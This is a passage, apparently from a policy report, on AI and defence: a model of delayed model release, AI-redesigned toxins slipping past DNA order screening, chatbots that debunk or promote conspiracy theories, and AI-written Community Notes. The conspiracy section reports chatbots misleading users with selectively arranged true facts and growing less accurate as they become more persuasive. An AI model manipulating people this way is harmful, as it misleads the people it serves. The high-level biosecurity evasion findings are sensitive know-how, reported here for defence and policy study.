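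The British centre's account also suggests that most attackers didn't need a model as good as Mythos Preview. Earlier AI-run campaigns also relied on basic security failings, and in March the NCSC found that such attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, as Woodward and Rogoyski report. Restricting the strongest models does little against this kind of attack, and basic security does far more if an organisation has the staff to maintain it.

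### When withholding a model delays the wrong people

Withholding an AI model may slow defenders more than it slows attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show when this would happen. It covers three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as states and organised criminals, can look for a substitute by stealing a model, buying access through an intermediary or using a foreign release. Defenders, who are spread across many separate organisations, can also look for a substitute but often have fewer ways to get one. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is freely available.

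Each sophisticated attacker finds a good enough substitute at a random time, at an average rate of λ_S per year. Defenders do so at the rate λ_D. If a group's rate is λ, the share with a substitute after t years is:

1 − e^(−λt)

Commey's starting values are 0.95 for attackers (λ_S) and 0.70 for defenders (λ_D), so the average wait for a substitute is about 13 months for attackers and 17 for defenders. After a year of restriction, 61% of attackers would have a substitute, but only 50% of defenders. Releasing the model at the start would therefore make a difference to 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders. If the model is equally useful to both groups, withholding it delays defenders more whenever λ_S is greater than λ_D.

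Release helps attackers more than defenders if defenders would find substitutes faster. With rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, release would add about 3.7 times as much ability to the attackers' side as to the defenders' after a year. Release can also favour attackers when the model is much more useful for attack than for defence, even if attackers would have found a substitute sooner.

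This comparison leaves out opportunistic attackers, who would gain almost the full benefit of a public release. Commey includes them in a broader measure of welfare:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

Here b is the benefit from using the model and H is the expected harm, both at time t. The discount rate ρ gives less weight to later years, and I is the one-off loss from being unable to recall a released model. H rises at an increasing rate as the attackers' lead over defenders grows, and it includes harm from misuse by opportunists. Defenders reduce harm more when many of them have access, because they know and protect different software.

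Commey compared four release policies, first with the starting values and then with 2,048 other combinations.

| Policy | Welfare with the starting values | Share of combinations in which it did best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then open release | −1.07 | 31% |
| Immediate open release with safeguards | −1.11 | 44% |
| Controlled access only | −1.46 | 18% |
| Immediate open release with few safeguards | −1.96 | 7% |

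Higher values are better, so giving defenders a head start comes out narrowly ahead with the starting values. Safeguards can be worthwhile even on an open model because they deter casual misuse, though experts can remove them. Controlled access does best when opportunistic misuse is severe and sophisticated attackers are slow to find substitutes.

Commey chose the values to illustrate the argument and didn't estimate them from data, so the percentages aren't the chances that each policy is right. When the ranges are wider, controlled access does best in 32% of combinations, almost level with safeguarded open release at 33%. The model also assumes that open release brings larger general benefits, such as privacy and local control. Commey calls the ordering of these benefits the model's most consequential structural assumption. A government that disagreed with that ordering could reach a different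 conclusion from the same equations.

The part that bears most directly on Glasswing is a formula for the chance that a head start works. It works if a typical defender puts protection in place before an attacker finds a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at the rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance is:

μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

The first and last rows below use Commey's own rates. The middle rows apply the formula to a five-month head start, about as long as the one before GLM-5.3.

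| Defender's average time to deploy protection | Attacker's average time to find a substitute | Length of head start | Chance that protection comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 13 months | 12 months | 70% |
| 5 months | 13 months | 5 months | 55% |
| 12 months | 13 months | 5 months | 29% |
| 24 months | 3 months | 12 months | 11% |

A hospital that takes a year to protect itself is about half as likely to finish in time as one that takes five months. In the last row, even a permanent head start would barely help, because most attackers would find a substitute before defenders finished.

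The formula assumes that attackers and defenders find models independently and at a steady rate. But GLM-5.3 gave both sides a strong model at the same time, so the real pattern is less regular. Hospitals may also install updates on fixed dates, and missing one can delay an update by months.

Hugging Face's experience shows how a restriction can delay a defender, but Commey cautions that nobody has measured how often commercial models refuse this kind of work. Nobody also knows how long sophisticated attackers take to find a substitute, or how long different defenders take to turn access into working protection. Gold Eagle, the US government's clearinghouse for software flaws, could help answer the last question, but the White House gave no repair times when it announced in July that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank findings.

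Commey recommends tying a defender-first release to completed work, such as tested patches and protected systems. A developer would have to check whether hospitals and other users had installed the fixes before treating the head start as a success. The developer would also have to review the plan if a comparable foreign model appeared first, as GLM-5.3 did.

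## Screening DNA orders against AI-designed proteins

Giving defenders early notice of a weakness helps most when only a few organisations have to fix it. In 2023, for example, Microsoft researchers found that AI could redesign toxic proteins so that the software DNA makers use to screen orders often missed them. The few companies that write this software updated it before the weakness became public.

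### How DNA makers check an order

A gene is a stretch of DNA that tells a cell how to make a protein. A scientist who wants to study a protein can order its gene from a company that makes DNA to customers' specifications. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* (2025) explains that screening software compares each order with genetic sequences from known toxins and pathogens (organisms that cause disease). If the order is too similar to any of them, the software flags it, and the company can ask who the customer is and why they want the DNA.

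The software needs a list of dangerous sequences to compare orders against. Governments keep lists of dangerous toxins and pathogens, but they don't organise them by sequence. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, therefore built a shared sequence database. In 2025 it set up a separate body to work with outside experts to determine which sequences every screening system should catch.

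Sequence similarity is only a clue to what a protein does, because two proteins with quite different sequences can do the same job. This mattered less when most of the proteins people ordered came from nature, where a toxin usually resembles its relatives. AI design tools can produce sequences that evolution never did, including some that might work like a known toxin without closely resembling it. These tools are dual-use, since scientists also use them to design medicines.

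### What the Microsoft study found

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann began their test with ricin, a potent toxin, and later extended it to 72 harmful proteins, including botulinum toxin and some that help viruses infect people. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the team generated roughly 76,000 redesigned versions of these proteins. They sent the redesigned versions to four developers of screening software, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025).

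The software flagged nearly all the proteins in their original form, but only some tools could reliably detect the redesigned versions. One missed more than 75% of the potential toxins. The developers then updated their tools. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports an average detection rate of 97% after the updates, but only for the designs that computer measures picked out as more likely to work like the original protein. (Nucleic acids are DNA and its close relative RNA.)

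About 3% of those designs still got through. It's hard to say how dangerous they are, because the team worked entirely on computers and made no protein. Many of the designs may do nothing. The computer measures could also have left out some designs that would work.

The 97% figure applies to the design tools that Microsoft used, and newer tools may produce proteins that are harder to recognise. In Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, Horvitz says he expects further weaknesses, some of them in areas of biology other than proteins. He wants screening to consider what a sequence does as well as how it looks, which is much harder than comparing two sequences. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that predicting which newly invented proteins would be dangerous is a significant future challenge.

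Several of the study's authors work for companies with a stake in the result. Two are from the DNA makers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT), and others are from RTX BBN, which makes screening software. Their involvement probably made the repair much faster, but some of them also helped assess their own companies' products.

There is little evidence from real attacks to compare with these tests. James Diggans, head of biosecurity at Twist, told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins. DNA makers therefore can't learn from frequent attacks, as hospitals can from break-ins. The lack of alarms is reassuring, but we can't infer from it how many people screening has deterred or whether it has missed anyone.

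### Releasing the findings in tiers

Horvitz's team borrowed its approach from coordinated disclosure in software. The researchers worked in confidence with DNA makers, biosecurity organisations and policymakers for ten months, and published in *Science* on 2 October 2025, once DNA makers had widely adopted the updates. Anthropic will soon give software maintainers 30 days to fix a serious flaw, but the screening team could take longer because few people knew about the problem and nobody seemed to be exploiting it.

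Publication was still risky after the repair, because the paper's data included designs for possible toxins and not every DNA maker screens its orders. The team consulted government agencies and international biosecurity organisations, which disagreed with each other. Some wanted the researchers to publish everything so that scientists elsewhere could repeat and extend the work, while others thought this would help attackers.

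Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the compromise. Anyone can read the paper, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, holds the sensitive data and code. It sorts them into tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most hazardous software. Researchers who want access must give their identity, employer and purpose. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.

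Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently. The scheme has rules for releasing material once it is no longer dangerous and for passing it to another organisation if IBBIS closes. Microsoft believes that *Science* is the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for hazardous findings.

This tiered access resembles the trusted access programmes for hacking models and has a similar drawback, since outsiders need permission to check the most sensitive results. AIChE describes IBBIS as neutral, but Tessa Alexanian, who co-wrote the study, worked there, so a critic of the study might prefer a different gatekeeper. The tiers also can't prevent a skilled person from doing similar work independently, because many protein design tools are open source. They make misuse less convenient, but the updated screening software has to provide most of the protection.

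### Why biology may favour attackers

Barnett and Scher's pessimism about defence in biology fits the study that Bengio and colleagues cite. The main reason to expect attackers to have the advantage is that defenders have to manufacture medical countermeasures and deliver them. A software company can write a patch once and copy it to a million computers at almost no cost. A vaccine has to go through trials, factories and clinics before it protects anyone, and each person needs their own dose. Even the first Covid vaccines, developed unusually fast, took most of a year to reach the public.

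A contagious disease keeps spreading while people wait for a vaccine. If 100 people are infected and the number doubles every week, there are 1,600 cases after four weeks and about 410,000 after 12. Real outbreaks slow down as people change their behaviour or become immune, but the example shows why Buterin wants vaccines within a month. AI might help scientists design a vaccine in days, but it would probably save much less time in trials and manufacturing.

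An attacker also needs the materials, equipment and laboratory skill that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and most people who could design a protein on a computer couldn't turn it into a weapon. The argument for an attacker's advantage is also much stronger for contagious diseases than for toxins, because a disease spreads from person to person without further effort by the attacker, while a toxin like ricin harms only the people it reaches.

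Supporters of screening argue instead that defenders can avoid the race between disease and vaccine by stopping the attack earlier. Wittmann and colleagues call DNA synthesis a "key choke point" because it is where a digital design becomes physical. If a company refuses a dangerous order, nobody has to develop a cure. Fixing a gap in screening also takes a software update, not factories or clinics.

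| | Flaw in hospital software | New contagious disease | Gap in DNA screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy | Patch | Vaccine or drug | Updated screening software |
| Who needs it | Everyone who runs the software | Much of the population | Companies that make DNA |
| Main delays | Checking and installing the patch | Trials, manufacturing and delivery | Companies that screen badly or not at all |

Screening is a good defense against attacks that depend on bought DNA, but it doesn't help with a pathogen taken from nature or a laboratory. It also has to work almost every time, because one missed order could be enough to start an outbreak. These limits are a reason to keep working on clean air, disease monitoring and faster vaccines, which help wherever the pathogen came from.

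### Precautions in the design tools

Developers can also add precautions to the AI tools themselves. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes giving people different levels of access according to the risk a tool poses. For example, a tool that predicts how easily a new virus spreads could help vaccine developers, but could also help someone design a more dangerous virus.

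Google DeepMind has tried another approach, a watermark for AI-designed proteins. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes it as a proof of concept that marks a protein without impairing its function. A DNA synthesis company could use the mark as evidence of where a design came from. But an unmarked protein could be natural or come from a tool that doesn't add watermarks, so the company would still have to screen the order.

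Neither measure can recall the open-source tools that people have already downloaded. Limits on computing power wouldn't help much either. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, studied digital harms such as disinformation and voice-cloning fraud, and found that small models on ordinary hardware could carry out nearly all of them. Predicting protein structures for medical research took more computing power than any of these campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop the research. Puri didn't examine biological attacks, but the result suggests that computing power is a poor way to separate harmful projects from useful ones. A DNA maker at least sees the sequence and knows who is paying for it.

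### Companies that don't have to screen

As of early December 2026, no US law requires every company that sells synthetic DNA to screen its orders. *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026), a briefing by the advocacy group ARI, quotes Twist's chief executive, Emily Leproust, as saying that the vast majority of DNA makers are good actors but some are not. An attacker needs only one company that doesn't screen its orders, however good the software is at the others.

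Screening began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from chemicals and showed how gene synthesis could be misused. Private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s. The US government later issued guidance, and in 2024 it introduced a framework that relied mostly on suppliers' own statements that they complied.

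The White House replaced that framework on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline set by an executive order. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers. These suppliers must screen orders, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. These machines will generally have to block any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised.

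According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), NIST will check the screening systems and test them by trying to find their weaknesses. These tests should provide the independent evidence that the Microsoft study lacked. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

These penalties are serious, but they apply only to people who want federal money. Private companies and individuals can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. The policy won't take full effect until October 2027, NIST's part depends on its budget, and a future president could change the rules.

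Congress could close the gap with binding rules for DNA makers. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would direct the Commerce Department to write those rules. The House has a similar bill. Neither has become law, and both will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless members pass them first. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the bills and pass the result early in the next Congress.

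Much of the industry wants regulation. Twist, IDT and Ginkgo Bioworks have endorsed the Senate bill, according to the Office of Senator Cotton. They have a commercial reason as well as a public-spirited one, since companies that screen compete with others that save money by not screening. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that scientists, security experts and former White House officials called in June for mandatory screening. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed the letter, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Screening is easy for AI companies to support because DNA makers and their customers would pay for most of it.

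A US law wouldn't directly bind a foreign company that sells only to foreign customers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins thinks US rules could spread through trade, because foreign suppliers would have to screen orders if they wanted American customers. She also warns of regulatory capture, in which regulated companies gain too much influence over the rules.

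Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, set targets for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants DNA to remain cheap and easy to buy for honest researchers.

If 80% of suppliers screened orders and 90% of those did it well, a dangerous order sent to a random supplier would meet effective screening 72% of the time. But attackers wouldn't choose at random if they knew which suppliers were careless. Monrad and colleagues therefore want public policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. This may be hard to reconcile with the new US policy, under which the government will publish a list of approved suppliers so that laboratories know where they can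 buy.

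## Chatbot conversations that correct false beliefs

DNA makers can refuse dangerous orders, but no company can stop a false claim from reaching everyone who might believe it. One defence against disinformation therefore tries to correct the belief itself. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether talking with an AI chatbot can persuade people to give up a false belief. It often can, but chatbots can be just as good at persuading people to adopt one.

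### The 2024 experiment

Many psychologists thought that facts would rarely change a conspiracy believer's mind, because the belief meets a need, such as feeling in control. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that earlier attempts had fallen short because they used general arguments, which didn't address the particular evidence each believer found convincing.

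The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, summarised each theory in a short statement, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then gave the model each person's reasons and rating, and told it to persuade them that the theory was wrong. The conversation had three rounds and took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the model about an unrelated topic. Everyone then rated their theory again.

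In the first of two studies, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who had discussed their theory than in the control group. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. Belief fell by about a fifth on average. After the conversation in the first study, 27% of participants rated their theory below 50, compared with 2% of the control group. The researchers contacted people from this study again after ten days and two months, and found no significant change.

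The published analysis contained mistakes. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error added stray rows to their public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people, down from 2,190, and the average fall in belief is still about 20%. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments, so it probably didn't depend on the mistakes.

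### What makes the conversations work

Facts seem to account for most of the effect of these conversations. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. One chatbot tailored its information to the person's claim, and another also appealed to their values. Both reduced belief more than a simple statement that the claim was incorrect, and their effects did not differ significantly.

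A much larger study of political persuasion had similar results. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared eight instructions to chatbots and found that telling them to present facts and evidence was the most persuasive. Telling the model to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Giving the model personal information about the listener increased persuasion by less than half a percentage point on average. Tailoring may still help, because any chatbot can respond to what a person writes during the conversation.

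Participants in the 2024 study knew they were talking to an AI. Those who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but belief fell by an estimated 7 to 14 points even among people with minimal trust in it. Knowing that a chatbot is meant to persuade may matter more. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that chatbots persuade people less when they disclose this purpose.

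The effect in the 2024 study was smaller for beliefs that people considered important. Belief fell by only about 6 points among those who gave their theory the highest importance rating. The subject of the theory mattered less, and belief fell significantly for 11 of the 12 common types, including by about 11 points for election fraud and 12 for Covid. Hopkins and colleagues found the largest falls among the strongest election deniers, though people with the strongest beliefs also have the most room to change.

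False beliefs about climate change may be harder to correct. Wang (2026), in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, asked US adults to check climate claims with ChatGPT. People who already accepted the scientific consensus found its answers more credible, so the people who most needed correcting probably trusted it least.

### When the fact-checker is wrong

A chatbot that debunks an old conspiracy theory can draw on years of published evidence. Recent news is harder to fact-check, especially for a model that can't search the web. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans. Some participants also saw a fact-check by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and others saw one by a person.

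ChatGPT correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines. It did much worse on the 20 true ones, calling three true and four false, and it was unsure about the other 13.

DeVerna and colleagues measured how well people told true headlines from false ones by subtracting the share of false headlines they believed from the share of true ones they believed. Human fact-checks improved this score by 18 percentage points, while ChatGPT's made no significant difference on average and sometimes did harm. When ChatGPT labelled a true headline false, belief in it fell by about 13 points. When its answer about a false headline was uncertain, belief rose by 9 points, perhaps because people took "it is possible" as mild support.

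*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent...* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports a newer test with GPT-5.1, which could search the web. One chatbot used left-leaning news outlets and another used right-leaning ones, and both were told to consult independent fact-checkers where possible. The 705 participants rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5 before and after asking about it. In the first study they used both chatbots, and in the second they chose one. The chatbots gave correct verdicts on 80 to 91% of headlines, depending on the chatbot, the study and whether the headline was true.

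| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, both chatbots | Change in trust, chosen chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline lowered trust in it about as much as a correct verdict raised it. If we leave out uncertain answers, a chatbot therefore increases trust in true headlines on average when it is right about them more than roughly half the time. GPT-5.1 was right well over half the time, but GPT-3.5 called more true headlines false than true. The study had no control group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so part of the change may have come from asking people again.

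Better accuracy can also make the remaining errors more convincing. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that chatbots answered 88% of questions about recent news correctly, and that the best reached about 95%. It warns that people rely more on a system that fails 5% of the time than on one that fails 30% of the time. A conversational style can also increase trust. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which people put more trust in a more conversational chatbot, even when it was badly wrong.

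One remedy is to choose the chatbot's evidence carefully. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims. The models had to predict which of six ratings professional fact-checkers had given each claim. They struggled, but did better with curated evidence. This kind of automated fact-checking still depends on human fact-checkers, because someone has to collect the evidence.

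### Using the same method to promote falsehoods

The 2024 researchers had told their model to argue against conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested what happens when a chatbot argues for them. They asked 3,996 Americans to each name a theory they were unsure about, and nearly all the theories named were false. A chatbot then argued for or against each person's theory.

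| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

The standard safeguards on GPT-4o made almost no difference, and it still tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. When told to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 usually argued against it instead, and belief fell by 14 points. A developer can therefore build a capable model that resists this misuse, but the other developers in the study hadn't done so.

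Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments made it about two thirds less effective at promoting a theory and left it nearly as effective at debunking one. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model ended up arguing against the theory. The remaining effect came largely from true facts that the model selected or arranged in misleading ways, so a fact-checker who examines one claim at a time would find little to correct. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned about propagandists using accurate summaries in this way.

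People didn't notice that they were being misled. They rated the chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories as more informative and more collaborative than the one that debunked them. User satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether a chatbot is honest.

Some results favour defenders. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell below where it had started. Debunking also reduced the share of people willing to publish a post supporting the theory by 24 percentage points, while the most effective promoters increased that share by only about 9. However, these were mock posts, and the corrections came immediately after the deception. A real propagandist wouldn't arrange a correction, and an outsider might not know whom to contact.

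### More persuasive and less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuasion on ordinary political questions, most of which have no single correct answer. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 issues with one of 19 models. The researchers measured how much participants' agreement with a political statement changed, compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation. They also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made.

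| Change to the chatbot | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 | Share of accurate claims fell by 12.5 points |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | Fell from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o |
| A second model that picked the most persuasive reply, used with open-weight models | 2.3 | Fell by 2.2 points |
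| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 | Larger models were more accurate if their later training was the same |

The models persuaded people mainly by making many checkable claims. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts. As it made more claims, a larger share of them were wrong.

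The falsehoods don't seem to have helped. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. This is good news for anyone building an honest chatbot, and it agrees with the later finding that GPT-4o could debunk theories about as well when told to be accurate. But a developer who trains a model only to persuade may unintentionally make it less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining the most persuasive features would shift people's views by 16 points, or 26 if they initially disagreed, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

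The effect on political opinions faded more than the effect on conspiracy beliefs. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people kept roughly 40% of the initial change in their political opinions. The effect could still matter in a close election if the conversations took place shortly before the vote.

The reply-picking method made a small open-weight model that can run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Persuasion therefore doesn't require access to the best models, and safeguards on commercial models would not stop a propagandist who used the small one.

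### Reaching people who didn't ask

Participants in all these experiments had agreed to take part, usually for money. In the experiment by He and colleagues, for example, they were paid $4 for about 20 minutes and had to ask the chatbot about every headline. Someone who comes across a false story while scrolling through social media has no such reason to stop and discuss it with a chatbot.

Suppose a social network invites 100,000 conspiracy believers to talk to a chatbot, and 1% accept. If those 1,000 people respond as participants did in the first 2024 study, about 250 more of them will drop below the midpoint of the belief scale than would have without the conversation. That is a good result for the people who take part, but nearly all of the 100,000 will still believe what they did before. The people who accept may also be the ones who already have doubts.

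It is unclear whether people would hold long political conversations with a chatbot outside a survey, which Hackenburg and colleagues call a critical bottleneck. Their participants talked for nine minutes on average, though they could have stopped after two exchanges and still been paid. DeVerna and colleagues gave some participants a button that revealed ChatGPT's verdict on each headline. About half of them used it for most headlines, and the others used it for only a few.

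Many people ask chatbots for fact-checks unprompted. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots. But people who ask whether a post is true are at least open to the possibility that it isn't, and a quick public reply is very different from an eight-minute conversation about a person's reasons for a belief. Platforms can reach people who don't ask by attaching notes to posts, but a note can't answer a reader's objections.

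People who can choose a chatbot may also choose one that shares their politics. In He and colleagues' second study, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. This did little harm in the experiment because both chatbots were usually right, but it would matter much more if one had been built to mislead.

### Who controls the chatbot

A chatbot that can correct millions of people also gives its operator influence over them. The operator chooses its instructions and sources, and decides which beliefs count as false. That decision is easy for a claim that the Earth is flat. But in a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, chatbots also changed opinions on questions such as taxation and immigration, where an operator could present its own politics as a correction. The researchers warn that powerful organisations with the best training methods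 could gain a substantial advantage in shaping public opinion.

Political loyalties may not protect people much from being persuaded by chatbots. In a study by He and colleagues, chatbots changed users' trust in headlines even when users saw the chatbots as politically distant. This ability to reach both sides makes an honest fact-checker more useful and a dishonest one more dangerous. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that people who trust AI were easier to move both towards and away from a conspiracy theory.

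Outside checks could reduce the danger. An operator could publish the chatbot's instructions and let independent researchers test it on claims from across the political spectrum. Testers would have to judge whole conversations, since a chatbot can mislead people with true statements. They would also have to repeat the tests, because a company can change a model or its instructions overnight.

If warning users that a chatbot is trying to persuade them makes it less persuasive, an honest operator who gives the warning will correct fewer false beliefs, while a propagandist can leave it out. A law could require large companies to give the warning, but it would be much harder to enforce against someone running an open-weight model on their own computer.

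## Community Notes and the removal of influence campaigns

A social network can show a correction to everyone who sees a false post, while a chatbot can correct only the people who talk to it. On X, volunteers write corrections called Community Notes, and other volunteers decide which ones appear. AI programs have also written notes since September 2025. Some AI developers try to stop disinformation earlier, by closing the accounts of propagandists who use their models.

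### Agreement between opponents

X shows a note only when raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. If approval from most raters were enough, the larger political side could attach its opinions to the other side's posts. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) describes how an algorithm finds the division that best explains raters' past votes, without anyone labeling them as liberal or conservative. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that this division closely follows politics in practice.

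*Birdwatch* (2022), which takes its title from the programme's original name, sets out the method. The algorithm tries to predict each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, i_u is the rater's generosity, and f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on the political axis. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that the product of f_u and f_n is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness after the algorithm has allowed for viewpoint, and X uses only this term to decide the note's status. In the 2022 version, X showed a note if i_n was at least 0.40 and marked it unhelpful if i_n was −0.08 or lower. Notes in between waited for more ratings.

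Suppose 80 raters have a position of +1 and 20 have a position of −1, and that μ and i_u add up to 0.3 for each rater. They rate two notes.

| | Helpful votes from the 80 | Helpful votes from the 20 | Total | i_n | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 80 | 2 | 82 | 0.25 | Not shown |
| Note B | 60 | 15 | 75 | 0.45 | Shown |

Note A's average rating is 1.0 on one side and 0.1 on the other. The equation fits both averages if i_n is 0.25 and f_n is 0.45, since 0.3 + 0.25 + 0.45 = 1.0 and 0.3 + 0.25 − 0.45 = 0.1. Both sides give note B an average of 0.75, so f_n is zero and i_n is 0.45. X shows only note B, even though note A gets more votes.

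The real algorithm has to estimate all these values at once. It also pulls i_n towards zero, so a note with few ratings gets a low score even if everyone likes it. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings before X will show it.

### AI writers and human raters

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI programs write notes alongside people, but having only people rate them. X adopted this arrangement on 2 September 2025. Anyone can now apply to run an AI writer, and X labels the AI writers' notes as AI-generated.

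*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how X limits these programs. A new writer first submits 50 trial notes. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a filter for abuse. Another model checks whether the notes address the post's claims without adding opinions. After that, a writer's daily limit depends on its score, which is the number of its notes that X showed minus the number that raters found unhelpful, divided by its total number of notes. A writer with 14 notes shown and 4 found unhelpful out of 100 scores 10% and may submit 50 notes a day. A score of 20% raises the limit to 500.

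The writers can also choose only from posts that X sends them. These are posts that readers have questioned, either by requesting a note or by asking the chatbot Grok whether the post is true.

The busiest AI writer is X's own Community Writer. Miller and colleagues work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, which runs it. One model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a note. Two versions of Grok then research those posts and draft notes, and other models reject weak drafts. In four weeks of June 2026, the program received 682,889 posts from its largest feed and drafted notes for 76,787 of them. It submitted notes on 8,981, and raters approved notes on 946. The program checks for new ratings every minute and can delete an unpopular note after only three ratings.

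### How AI notes compare with human ones

AI notes look better or worse than human notes depending on which notes researchers compare.

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the R Street Institute, a US think tank, covers all notes from September 2025 to March 2026. X showed AI notes about twice as often as human ones. The comparison is uneven because AI writers work from posts that readers have already flagged, while people can write about any post, including those few raters will ever see. Li and Bakker avoided this problem by building their own AI writer and comparing its notes with human notes on the same posts.

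| Comparison | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| All notes, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Notes on the same posts, November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| The same posts, counting only people who rated every note on a post | 2.4% | 1.9% |

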